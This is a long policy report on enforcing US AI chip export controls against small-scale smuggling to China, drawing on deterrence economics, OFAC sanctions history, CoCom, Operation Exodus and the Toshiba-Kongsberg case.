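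Officials expect a ban to be hard to enforce. According to UDN's *出口管制擬升級*, the economics ministry told a hearing on the bill that smuggling is extremely hard to prevent because high-performance chips are small and valuable. It also said that many small and medium-sized firms have no internal system for checking their exports. These problems are worst for small deals, because a small firm that sells two servers a year has less reason than Nvidia to pay a compliance officer and may not recognise a suspicious buyer.

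### Hong Kong

Hong Kong licenses trade in strategic goods under its own law, which follows international control lists. It also enforces UN Security Council sanctions, but not measures that one country has imposed alone. The city's leader, John Lee, defended this position in October 2022, after a yacht linked to a Russian businessman under Western sanctions anchored in the harbour. He said officials could not act on such measures without a legal basis in Hong Kong.

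American AI chip controls fall into that category. Hong Kong's customs officers have no reason to stop a shipment of servers, whatever its size, if the paperwork is honest and the goods are not on Hong Kong's own list. The policy is unlikely to change without Beijing's approval, because the central government is responsible for Hong Kong's foreign affairs.

BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so sending a controlled chip there already requires a licence. The United States can also put Hong Kong companies on the Entity List, but this works poorly against a small trader who can register a new company. Hong Kong appears often in the evidence on small shipments. It was the destination for some of the 50 shipments that C4ADS identified and for the eight servers that had passed through Japan.

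### Mainland China

American export controls have no legal force in China, so a vendor in Shenzhen can advertise H100s openly. Importers must still declare the chips and pay tax, mainly a 13% value-added tax. Chinese courts generally treat evading import tax as a crime once an individual has evaded 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). At $30,000 a chip, four undeclared H100s would pass that threshold. The threshold exists to protect tax revenue, but it makes China the only place covered here where quantity affects criminal liability.

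Chinese customs officers seem to have taken little interest in the chips until 2025, as long as importers paid. Then Beijing began pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that customs had sent teams to major ports to inspect semiconductor shipments. The teams first looked for the weaker chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, such as the H20, and later also for smuggled high-end chips. In January 2026 Reuters reported that officials had told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted, even though Washington had just agreed to its sale.

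China later let some H200s in, though by Grunewald's estimate far fewer than the United States had approved for Chinese buyers. Beijing's restrictions probably explain part of the difference. So Chinese and American officials have at times blocked the same chips, China to help its own chipmakers and the United States to hold back Chinese AI.

The effect of the inspections on small dealers is hard to measure because China hasn't published its seizures by size. The inspections may hurt small dealers more than large importers, because losing a single server could wipe out months of a small dealer's profit. Prices are consistent with tighter supply. In 2024, some sellers offered H100 servers at about $37,500 per chip, while Northwestern Polytechnical University paid more than $60,000 for each H200 in October 2026. But the H200 is a better chip, and a university contract may include installation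 or other equipment, so the inspections may account for little of the increase. They didn't end the trade, because Chinese universities were still buying restricted chips two or three at a time a year after the inspections began.

### Where the record is too thin

Thailand, Indonesia and Japan also appear on the smuggling routes but apparently haven't prosecuted anyone for it. Thailand appears in two of the American cases. Indonesia was the main route in the Taiwanese case, and Japan was a minor one. Taiwanese and American prosecutors brought all the known charges. The United Arab Emirates has no publicly known prosecution over AI chips either, but officials there could refuse a shipment or cancel a company's licence without announcing it.

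Even where governments have acted, there are too few cases to say how they treat small deals. The record is mainly one set of prosecutions in Singapore, another in Taiwan and a few airport seizures in Malaysia, all concerning organised groups that handled at least dozens of servers. The public evidence is consistent with officials ignoring people who sell a few chips, failing to find them or settling their cases quietly.

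### Why these governments act

Pressure from Washington is the most obvious reason other governments act. Malaysia introduced its 2025 permit rule after such pressure, according to the Reuters report *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Taiwan's planned ban follows from a trade agreement in which the United States cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Under the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, The Vanguard USA reports.

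Governments also want to keep buying the chips. Singapore's 2025 advisory linked enforcement to "continued access to leading edge technology" for legitimate companies. Johari told Malaysian operators that they could have American chips if they complied with American rules. But cooperation is limited on both sides. Singaporean authorities said in November 2026 that American authorities had given them little information or help in a 2025 investigation that included Megaspeed.

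Malaysia's data centre business gives it reasons both for and against strict enforcement. Data centre and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion of the 350.4 billion ringgit of investment that the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Losing either access to Nvidia's chips or Chinese customers would put that investment at risk. Chinese customers lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, the state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the new American rules could cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case.

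This gives Malaysia more reason to police smuggling than renting. Smuggled servers earn Malaysian data centres nothing, so stopping them costs the country little, while turning away a large Chinese tenant could leave a building half empty. Small smugglers should therefore be a politically easy target, but they are hard to find when Malaysia does not know who imported the chips.

A single sale can become a problem for a government if someone traces the hardware. The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai was discovered because its serial number appeared in documents for a loan that a Chinese company had secured against computing equipment, according to People News' *技嘉GB300捲流向中國疑雲*, a Taiwanese report. Gigabyte's shares fell by almost 7% at one point on 30 November 2026, and reporters asked a Taiwanese minister whether the government would tighten its controls. He said Taiwan would discuss any further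 restrictions with the United States.

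## Is it better to police many small purchases or a few large shipments?

BIS probably does more good by putting most of its investigators on large shipments, because a large case can take about as long as a small one and stops far more computing power. But if officials ignored small purchases, smugglers could split their orders and keep buying chips. BIS therefore has to decide how much cheap, routine checking of small buyers to keep alongside its big investigations. Nobody has tested either approach on AI chips, so the best guides are economic theory and a study of how the US Treasury punishes companies that break financial sanctions.

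### When smuggling pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. In the simplest version, a penalty deters someone if its size, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, is greater than the gain. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gave the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which is an expected punishment of $100. That would deter someone who stood to gain $50 from the offence, but not someone who stood to gain $150.

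A government can therefore deter people by catching more of them or by punishing them harder. Harder punishment is usually cheaper, because a large fine takes no more investigators to impose than a small one. Becker reported a common view among people with experience of the courts that the chance of punishment affects crime more than its severity does, though none of the prominent theories explained why. If that view is right, a few large fines deter less than multiplying the chance of a fine by its size suggests.

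Epoch AI lists a deal in which a trader bought about 2,000 chips for $50 million and resold them for $103 million, a gain of about $26,500 per chip. BIS's maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or $374,474, whichever is greater. If the value is what the Chinese buyer paid, the maximum for this deal is $206 million. The deal would stop being worthwhile for the trader if the chance of paying that maximum reached roughly 26% (53 divided by 206).

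At the same prices, the calculation for other quantities looks like this:

| Chips sold | Gain | Maximum civil penalty | Chance of the maximum penalty needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26,500 | $374,474 | 7% |
| 2 | $53,000 | $374,474 | 14% |
| 3 | $79,500 | $374,474 | 21% |
| 4 | $106,000 | $412,000 | 26% |
| 2,000 | $53 million | $206 million | 26% |

The required chance stays the same from four chips upwards, because the gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the number of chips. It is lower for one to three chips because the fixed sum applies. That sum normally rises with inflation, but the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the 2026 adjustment because a lapse in government funding left it without October 2025 inflation data, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

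These figures are illustrative and change a lot with the assumptions. If BIS valued the transaction at the $50 million purchase price, the required chance would double to 53%. If the government also confiscated the $103 million in proceeds, it would fall to about 17%. The gain also excludes the costs of shipping, middlemen and shell companies, so the trader's real profit was smaller.

The mark-up also affects how likely the maximum penalty must be to cancel a dealer's gain. Another dealer on Epoch AI's list bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and resold them for $230 million, a gain of only about $10,400 per chip. An 11% chance of the maximum penalty would have cancelled that gain. In general, if a dealer resells chips at *m* times the purchase price, the required chance is (*m* − 1) divided by 2*m*, which is always below 50%. It is 17% when chips sell in China for one and a half times their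 original price and 25% when they sell for double.

The maximum fine is therefore high enough, in theory, to deter most dealers if BIS catches about a quarter of them. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, but that can include cases found only by journalists. BIS also rarely imposes the maximum fine. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) reports that Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, agreed in October 2026 to pay $2 million to settle 66 alleged violations. That is about $30,000 per violation, or 8% of the fixed maximum. If BIS fined the seller of a single chip the same amount, it would have to catch 87% of such sellers to make the trade unprofitable. BIS would probably punish a deliberate sale of AI chips to China more severely than Lambda's software updates, but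 the fine might still be well below the maximum.

Offenders also can't pay more than they have. The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who developed Becker's approach, argue that prison becomes useful when offenders are too poor for fines to deter them. A shell company has nothing to lose, however large the fine. The people behind it may have plenty to lose, but many live where neither BIS nor an American court can reach them, so their expected penalty is close to zero whether they sell one chip or a thousand.

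### Why penalties should grow with the offence

Stigler explained why a government shouldn't impose the harshest penalty for every offence, even if harsh punishment costs it little. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. The penalty has to rise with the size of the offence to give an offender a reason to stop at a small one. Stigler called this marginal deterrence.

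The chip rules only partly scale penalties to the number of chips. The maximum fine is the same for one, two or three chips. The fourth adds about $37,500, and each one after that adds $103,000. Prison terms rise much less, because the starting range in the sentencing guidelines doesn't depend on the number of chips. A dealer who already risks prison for one server therefore has little legal reason to stop there.

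Stigler argued that a larger offence should also bring a higher chance of being caught, because the state pursues serious offenders more tenaciously. Where sentences barely rise with quantity, that higher chance has to provide most of the deterrence against larger shipments. If BIS pursued a single server as hard as a warehouse full, smugglers would have little reason to keep their shipments small. Small shipments are better for the government because they probably cost smugglers more per chip.

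This argument for pursuing large shipments assumes that harm grows at least in proportion to quantity. Stigler went further, assuming that a theft of $1,000 does more than twice the harm of a theft of $500. That is plausible for training AI models, because 10,000 chips in one data centre can train a model that would be hard to train on the same chips spread among a thousand owners. The reverse may be true of military research, where a weapons laboratory with no modern chips could gain more from its first eight than a large company gains from its next eight. The original 2022 controls rested on this view, since BIS judged that even small quantities could help China's military. How much attention small purchases deserve therefore depends on which harm the government most wants to prevent.

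### The case for concentrating on large shipments

Investigators have to trace payments, search phones and interview witnesses whether a scheme moved 400 chips or 40,000. Charges took more than two years in both the Janford case, which involved a few hundred chips, and the $170 million Thai case. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Supermicro investigation probably needed far more staff than either. Still, the work almost certainly doesn't vary by a factor of thousands between cases, as the number of chips does.

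Large cases can also bring in large fines. Grunewald and Fist calculated that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million, more than BIS's annual budget. They also estimated that smugglers in just three cases had probably made more than twice BIS's yearly enforcement budget in profit. To impose $206 million in fines on people who each sold one chip, BIS would need 550 maximum penalties. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 53 administrative actions for all the goods it controls, according to Mondaq.

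Stopping a bulk diversion can also cut off small sales, since many of the chips that Shenzhen vendors sell in ones and twos may come from bulk shipments. If so, a case against a supplier would affect every stall that sells its chips, whereas the supplier could find another stall if only one faced a case.

Blanket checks on small buyers would mostly cast suspicion on honest people. Suppose one in 100 small buyers is a smuggler, and a list of warning signs flags 90% of smugglers and 5% of honest buyers. Among 10,000 small buyers, the list would flag 90 smugglers and 495 honest buyers, so about 85% of those flagged would be honest. These numbers are invented, but even a fairly accurate test can flag mostly honest people when few of the people it covers are guilty.

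Honest buyers then have to prove their innocence, which costs more per chip for a small order. If a seller spends $5,000 checking a customer, the check adds 20% to the price of one $25,000 chip but 0.01% to a $50 million order. A distributor might reasonably stop selling single servers to universities and start-ups in some countries. Stigler complained that enforcement agencies usually don't count the costs they impose on other people, and so have little reason to keep them down.

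Small firms also get less help with the rules than they used to. CSIS reported in September 2026 that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties were rising. A large chipmaker can hire lawyers to make up for missing guidance, but a reseller with ten employees may have nobody to ask. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) proposed four steps to keep the cost of compliance manageable.

BIS does not necessarily choose the cases that reduce smuggling most. Stigler observed that enforcement agencies justify their budgets by listing what they have done. His example was the Federal Trade Commission, which reported inspecting 12,625 plants in a year to check the labels on furs and textiles. It is hard to tell from such a figure whether the agency did too much or too little. According to Mondaq, BIS reported that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324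 million in 2025. One very large settlement can greatly raise such a total, so an agency that wants to show results has a reason to prefer large cases even when smaller ones would deter more smuggling.

### The case for policing small purchases

Smugglers can adapt to a policy of ignoring small orders by splitting up their purchases. A buyer who knew that Nvidia's staff had to visit only customers ordering more than eight servers, for example, could order eight at a time and avoid the visit. Buyers have the same incentive under any size threshold they know about, whether a company or a government sets it.

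Splitting orders, though, gives officials more chances to catch the smuggler. Stigler's formula for the chance of at least one detection in *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of detection for each offence. The trader who moved 2,000 chips could have bought them as 250 separate eight-chip servers. If officials checked 1% of such purchases at random, the chance that they would check at least one of the 250 is 92%. If half the checks missed the problem, the chance of detecting at least one would still be 71%.

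Checking a random 1% of small buyers can therefore do a lot against a smuggler who splits orders, while leaving 99% of honest buyers alone. If there were 10,000 small buyers a year, that would mean 100 visits, about 5% of the end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025. If orders below some size were never checked, a smuggler could place any number of them with no chance of a check.

The answer depends on whether investigators can use one bad order to find others. If 250 shell companies each bought one server and nothing connects them, the smuggler loses only a server and a company that took a few days to register when one is caught. If they share a bank account, a freight company or a director, catching one can expose them all. This suggests that BIS should choose small cases mainly for the links they might reveal.

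Some recent cases have grown this way. Malaysian customs officers linked their airport seizure to several other smuggling attempts, and a packing list for 27 servers became part of the evidence in the $300 million Lui case. But both shipments held more than 200 chips. No public case began with one or two chips and led to a large network, although officials might not announce how a case started.

A small dealer can also be a useful witness. Someone who faces prison over one server has a strong reason to name the supplier, but the threat is realistic only if prosecutors sometimes bring small cases.

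Tolerating small-scale smuggling might also help larger smuggling networks develop. Grunewald and Aird expected smuggling to increase further as it became more common, because the risk to a smuggler's reputation would fall. Small deals also let buyers, sellers and freight companies learn whom they can trust. Consistent with this, reporters found sales of tens of chips in 2023 and thousands in 2024, and prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme grew over time. But Chinese demand for computing power was rising quickly in the same period, and Nvidia was producing many more H100s, so large networks might well have appeared even if BIS had caught every small-scale smuggler.

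Officials can deal with many small violations without a full investigation. In fiscal year 2025 BIS issued 455 warning letters, nearly nine for each administrative action, and reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures. Seizing the goods punishes a small dealer quickly but is a weak deterrent on its own. At the prices in the earlier example, a dealer would pay about $200,000 for eight chips and sell them at a profit of about $212,000. Officials would have to seize just over half of all such shipments before the dealer stopped making money. A 1980s customs campaign against technology smuggling to the Soviet bloc relied on similar detentions and seizures, with mixed results.

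### From many small fines to a few enormous ones

The US Treasury has tried both approaches through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces economic sanctions. These forbid most dealings with certain countries, companies and people. *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales* (2020), by the political scientists Bryan Early and Keith Preble, examines OFAC's record from 2003 to 2018. It uses a commercial website's collection of OFAC enforcement actions to study how cases began, what made OFAC act and what determined the size of its fines.

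They found that OFAC changed its strategy at around the time Barack Obama became president. Under George W. Bush it went "fishing", fining a large number of violators small amounts. Under Obama it went "whale-hunting", with fewer cases and far larger fines. Early and Preble summarised the figures in an article for New York University's law school:

| | 2003–2008 (Bush) | 2009–2016 (Obama) |
|---|---|---|
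| Enforcement actions per year | 90 | 20 |
| Share against foreign companies or organisations | 4% | 20% |
| Average fine for an American firm | $31,658 | $2.3 million |
| Average fine for a foreign firm | $2.6 million | $139 million |

Two changes made this possible. OFAC shifted its attention from Cuba, where many violations were small, to Iran, where international banks had handled large volumes of forbidden payments. Then in 2007 Congress raised the maximum penalty to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS now uses the same formula for chips. The maximum applied to each transaction separately, so a bank that had processed thousands of forbidden payments could face a very large total penalty. OFAC used this formula in large cases against Credit Suisse, ING and BNP Paribas. Portela (2021), in *Article Review 147*, praised the study but thought it could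 have said more about what drove the change.

Average fines depended heavily on single cases. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, reported that OFAC took 153 actions against companies in 2003, with an average fine of $22,858, and seven in 2018, with an average of about $8.2 million. The total therefore rose from about $3.5 million to $58 million. But the French bank Société Générale paid $53 million of the 2018 total, so the other six fines averaged less than $1 million. Similarly, Cadence paid most of BIS's fines for fiscal year 2025, and the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. At the earlier prices, a fine of that size would cancel the gain from about nine smuggled chips.

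### Did whale-hunting work?

Early and Preble argue that one enormous penalty frightens more companies than a hundred small ones, because people remember a huge fine and give little thought to how unlikely they are to receive one. This contradicts Becker's model, which multiplies the size of a fine by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $10 million deters a company exactly as much as a 10% chance of losing $1 million. It also contradicts the courtroom view, which Becker reported, that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity.

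*Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson, 2022) is the best test of whether enforcement works at all. It compared OFAC's penalties from 2003 to 2015 with American trade with sanctioned countries and found that trade fell after enforcement actions. Early and Peterson had argued beforehand that more frequent and more severe penalties would each strengthen the effect. Their result supports enforcement in general more clearly than it supports pursuing a few large cases over many small ones.

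Olson (2026), in *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action*, reports that Preble and Early later studied fines against 207 firms and found that the best-known foreign firms paid about 18 times as much as the least known. They also found that a $4.1 million fine against Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, led to more than 100 news reports, while a larger fine against a little-known insurance firm led to seven. Olson notes that they didn't test whether smaller companies changed their behaviour as a result.

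It is also possible that OFAC's large fines worked on banks but did little about everyone else. OFAC took about 70 fewer actions a year under Obama than under Bush, and the study doesn't show what happened to the small violations OFAC had stopped pursuing. If those violations increased, the records wouldn't show it, because OFAC was no longer looking for them.

### How far this carries over to chips

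In *The Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, Early and Preble (2021) explained that foreign banks were unusually good targets because they had committed many violations, needed access to the American financial system and could afford to pay. They doubted that the approach would work as well in other industries, where few companies carry out thousands of forbidden transactions. Berkshire Hathaway's fine for 144 apparent violations was tiny compared with its annual revenue of more than $254 billion.

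Part of this problem doesn't arise with chips, which are so expensive that a single order for 2,000 can carry a maximum penalty of $206 million. But smugglers fail the other tests. A shell company can't pay a fine, and fining a company nobody has heard of would attract little attention. A trader in Shenzhen who buys through middlemen may not need a licence, an American bank account or a good reputation.

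The companies most like the banks are the lawful sellers of the chips, such as Nvidia, the large server makers and their distributors. Every smuggled Nvidia chip starts with one of them. They have money and depend on American permission to trade, and a large fine against any of them would be front-page news. If BIS fined a server maker several hundred million dollars for ignoring warning signs, its competitors would probably check all their customers more carefully, including those who order one server. Pursuing a few large targets might therefore be the cheapest way to police small purchases, because private companies would do most of the checking.

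BIS can only do this if the supplier has broken the law. Lenovo's sale of chips to a Texas company in the Gatekeeper case looked lawful. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro itself, and they say the defendants deceived its compliance staff. A company that asked reasonable questions and was convincingly lied to is a poor target for an enormous fine. Enforcement that is too harsh could also deter lawful trade. Portela describes frightened banks refusing lawful payments for humanitarian work in sanctioned countries, and frightened chip distributors could likewise refuse to sell to universities in Malaysia or Thailand.

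Large fines can also encourage companies to report themselves. Early and Preble found that 67% of OFAC's cases in Trump's first term came from voluntary disclosures, up from 32% under Obama. They suggested that either companies feared large penalties enough to accept small, certain ones, or OFAC had lost so many experienced staff that it was finding fewer violations itself. BIS also gives lighter penalties to companies that come forward, so a rise in its self-reported cases could be just as hard to interpret. Smugglers who use shell companies won't report themselves, so BIS would still need its own investigators to find them.

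## Does enforcement tighten when a government sees a greater threat?

Governments have tightened enforcement in response to a greater threat before, though slowly and rarely for that reason alone. In the early 1980s, American customs officers roughly quadrupled their seizures in about a year because the government believed the Soviet Union was building its weapons with Western technology. Japan doubled its export control staff in 1987, but only after an embarrassing scandal and after the US Congress had begun to consider sanctions. Since January 2025, American politicians have voiced alarm about AI chips, while the government has tightened some controls and loosened others.

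A greater threat tightens enforcement only if officials enforce the rules more strictly because they see a greater strategic danger, and not just because more people are breaking the rules. A stricter rule alone doesn't count as tighter enforcement, and a rise in arrests may only mean that smuggling has grown.

The best evidence would be a comparison of enforcement budgets, staff, cases and penalties before and after the perceived threat changed, adjusted for the size of the trade. Speeches and letters from Congress only help show when the perception changed. Even good figures would not fully show how effective enforcement is. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed American export enforcement but could not directly judge its effectiveness because nobody knew how many illegal exports went undetected (GAO 1993).

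In a statement published by International Information Programs, a US government information service, the Customs Service said that its export enforcement had shifted as international threats changed, especially after September 2001. An agency seeking funding has an incentive to say this, so the figures are better evidence.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union

From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It kept common lists of goods, and members agreed to restrict exports of those goods to the Soviet Union and other communist states. Each member enforced the lists with its own officials and courts.

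An earlier GAO review found that American licensing decisions became more restrictive during periods of confrontation with Moscow and more permissive during periods of cooperation. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the Carter administration suspended all outstanding licences for exports to the Soviet Union within weeks. It then stopped asking CoCom for exceptions to the common lists and persuaded the other members to stop too. The Reagan administration went further and, according to the US National Academies, got the allies to hold a ministerial meeting in January 1982, CoCom's first in 25 years.

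The allies didn't see the same threat, however. *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (Mastanduno, 1990) describes how the United States and Western Europe disagreed about the value of trade with the East, whether restricting it worked, and how it affected their security. American officials generally wanted broader and deeper restrictions.

The disagreement peaked in 1982, over controls separate from CoCom's lists. Washington forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to sell oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, partly in response to martial law in Poland. The French government ordered companies to honour their contracts, and in August Dresser France, an American-owned firm, shipped three compressors. The Commerce Department cut the firm off from American goods, but softened the penalty within weeks and lifted it on 13 November, while Poland was still under martial law.

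A greater perceived threat can also weaken enforcement of each controlled item. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) apply lessons from CoCom to today's controls on China. They argue that control lists grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect, and that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. By the early 1980s the American list had grown to include Speak & Spell, a children's toy, because it contained a microprocessor. Every such item takes up inspectors' time. BIS ran a similar risk in November 2026 when it extended licence requirements to five more countries, which gave its officers many more lawful buyers to deal with.

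### Operation Exodus

The clearest case of a threat leading to tougher enforcement is Operation Exodus, which the US Customs Service began in 1981 to stop illegal exports of arms and advanced technology. The United States had previously made only token inspections of outgoing cargo. The Defense Department, which worried most about Soviet weapons, paid $28 million in emergency funding to start the operation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Russians Sweating'* (1985). That is roughly $95 million in today's money, about twice what Congress recently added to BIS's annual budget.

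*Technology and East-West Trade*, a 1983 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the first results. Customs officers detained 2,481 shipments in fiscal year 1982 and seized 765 of them (31%), worth about $56 million. In 1981 they had seized 196 shipments worth $9 million.

Officers seized 31% of the shipments they detained, but nobody could say how many of those seizures were attempts to smuggle goods to the Soviet bloc and how many came from paperwork mistakes. Officers released the other 69%, and detentions lasted three to five days on average. The Commerce Department, which detained far fewer shipments that year, seized about 41% of them, perhaps because it chose them more carefully.

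GAO doubted that cargo inspection could achieve much. Inspectors could look at only a fraction of a growing volume of exports, which left from many ports and increasingly in sealed containers. They often couldn't tell whether an item needed a licence. Some goods also left the country lawfully and became illegal exports only when somebody sent them on, and many AI chips reach China this way today. Theodore Wu, who ran enforcement at Commerce, thought inspection had a role but that investigators did best when they started as close to the source as possible.

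Exodus did reach small deals. The average seized shipment was worth about $73,000, or around $250,000 today, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. A few valuable cargoes may have raised that average, so a typical seizure was probably smaller. William von Raab, the head of Customs, claimed in 1985 that the Soviets had once taken technology out by the truckload but now had to use shopping bags. He was defending his own programme and offered no measurements. If he was right, though, tougher enforcement had pushed smugglers towards smaller shipments, and any further enforcement would have to target those.

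After the Afghan invasion, the government tightened the rules within a month, but it needed about two years to build up the means to enforce them. Carter froze licences within weeks, but the Exodus programme started more than a year and a half later. In 1981 Congress raised the maximum civil penalty for breaking national security controls from $10,000 to $100,000 per violation. In April 1982 the Commerce Department's inspector general still found that its enforcement unit had too few trained people, outdated methods and no overall strategy.

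### When the Soviet threat faded

If enforcement rises with a threat, it should also fall when the threat recedes. GAO's 1993 review covers the years in which the Soviet bloc collapsed, and its totals seem at first to fit the claim well:

| | Fiscal year 1988 | Fiscal year 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence applications received | 97,902 | 25,631 | −74% |
| Customs agents' time on illegal export cases (staff years) | 129 | 89 | −31% |
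| Criminal cases opened by Customs | 659 | 333 | −49% |
| Shipments seized by Customs | 162 | 53 | −67% |
| Defendants indicted in Customs cases | 36 | 4 | −89% |
| Civil fines imposed by Commerce | $1.0 million | $3.6 million | +252% |
| Warning letters sent by Commerce | 61 | 348 | +470% |

Both agencies attributed the drop in criminal results partly to the relaxation of controls. Customs officials said they paid less attention to enforcing the law on dual-use goods as they worried less about exports to the former Soviet bloc.

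But the trade that needed policing had shrunk even faster than the enforcement effort. In 1990 CoCom agreed to free many goods from control, and licence applications fell by about three-quarters. For every thousand applications, Customs agents' time rose from 1.3 staff years in 1988 to 3.5 in 1992, and new criminal cases rose from about 7 to 13, while indictments fell from 0.37 to 0.16. Licence applications are a rough measure of the trade that needed policing, since they count lawful deals and not smuggling. By this measure, officials put more effort into policing each controlled export, even though they brought fewer indictments.

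In the same years, the Gulf War drew attention to another growing threat, Iraq's weapons programmes. In late 1990 the United States announced new controls on goods that could help make weapons of mass destruction. These covered simpler products with many innocent uses, and whether they applied often depended on the buyer. Customs officials told GAO that such cases were harder to prove and appealed less to investigators and juries. Criminal enforcement results fell in the two years after the new controls, so the greater threat did not bring more prosecutions when the controlled goods became harder to recognise.

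Commerce's enforcement budget grew by 4% after inflation between 1988 and 1992, but its main enforcement office shrank from 111 people to 79 because pay and overtime per agent rose. In May 1992 some investigations also stalled for months while the two agencies argued over whether Commerce agents needed to travel abroad.

### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale

In April 1981 the Soviet Union ordered four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, for a total of $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* describes them as two storeys high, more than 220 tonnes each, and able to carve propellers 30 feet across. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was sending a simpler model that CoCom allowed, for civilian use. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied computer controls. The machines went to a factory in Leningrad, where they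 could make smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter.

A former employee of the trading company involved had written to CoCom about the sale in 1985. MITI asked Toshiba Machine about it and accepted the company's denial. Japan acted only after the story became public in the spring of 1987. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that by July, MITI's minister had promised to double the staff overseeing export controls from 40 to 80, improve company inspections, and give prosecutors more time to bring charges. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan moves swiftly to tighten control of technology transfers* (1987) reported that the new law raised the maximum prison sentence for violations affecting national security from three years to five, and the maximum export ban from one year to three.

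Toshiba Machine received a light punishment because the courts applied the old law. A Tokyo court fined it about $15,000, less than 0.1% of the price of the machines, and gave two executives suspended sentences. The government also banned the company from exporting to the Eastern bloc for a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The judgment by the Tokyo District Court (1988) covered cutter heads for the machines, which the company had exported without permission.

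Other companies faced closer scrutiny, even over modest sums. In December 1987 the authorities charged Tomei Commercial, an Osaka trading firm, with sending $74,000 worth of electronic testing equipment (a little over $200,000 today) to North Korea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Tomei had made the shipments in 1985 and 1986, before the scandal, so officials apparently looked for earlier violations they had missed or ignored.

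Nearly three years after the affair, the National Academies judged that Japan was still committed to a far more rigorous system than it had ever had, although changes in Eastern Europe were by then weakening the reasons for it. The reform had limits. The Christian Science Monitor found that MITI decided which cases other ministries saw, and consulted the defence agency only a few times a month.

Greater fear of the Soviet Union was probably not the main reason for Japan's reform. Soviet submarines were no newer in 1987 than in 1985, when the letter arrived, but by 1987 the public knew about the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales and Congress was preparing sanctions against a large Japanese exporter. The Soviet threat mattered to Japan partly because it mattered so much to the United States. In a September 1987 statement held by the Reagan Library (1987), the American government said that the sales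 had "undermined our common security", and it praised Japan's changes and a law that Norway was about to introduce.

### Alarm over DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model called R1 in January 2025 that came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Two days later, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had got around the controls and that this had to end. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China asked the White House to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip. In April the committee called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security and pressed Nvidia about its sales across Asia.

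So the perceived threat rose sharply in both parties, but BIS's budget grew only later. Congress's March 2025 spending law left it unchanged for the rest of the fiscal year, and the following year's budget raised it by 23%. The administration's much larger request for fiscal year 2027 is consistent with growing concern about China, but people had been calling for a bigger BIS budget for years before DeepSeek.

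The prosecutions are even harder to connect to DeepSeek. In August 2025, seven months after R1, American agents made the first known AI chip arrests, in the ALX Solutions case, but those defendants had bought their chips in 2023 and 2024. In February 2025, weeks after the alarm over DeepSeek began, Singapore charged three men over server sales, but an anonymous tip-off had started that investigation.

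Arrests also did not clearly outpace smuggling. BIS reported 45% more indictments and arrests across all controlled goods in 2025 than in 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2025 is twice Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024. If both estimates are roughly right, the chance of arrest per smuggled chip may have fallen in the year after DeepSeek.

The government both tightened and loosened the rules. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, much as the House committee's leaders had suggested. It reversed course in July, and in December it decided to allow H200 sales. Some people drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek, since the controls might look pointless if a Chinese firm could do so well with weaker chips. DeepSeek said it had trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China and could legally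 sell there until October 2023. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they were helping Chinese chipmakers.

Two officials can therefore agree that Chinese AI is dangerous but disagree about whether to police chip sales more strictly, because one might respond to the danger by trying to keep American hardware out of China and the other by trying to keep Chinese developers dependent on it.

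### The hacking ability of models in 2026

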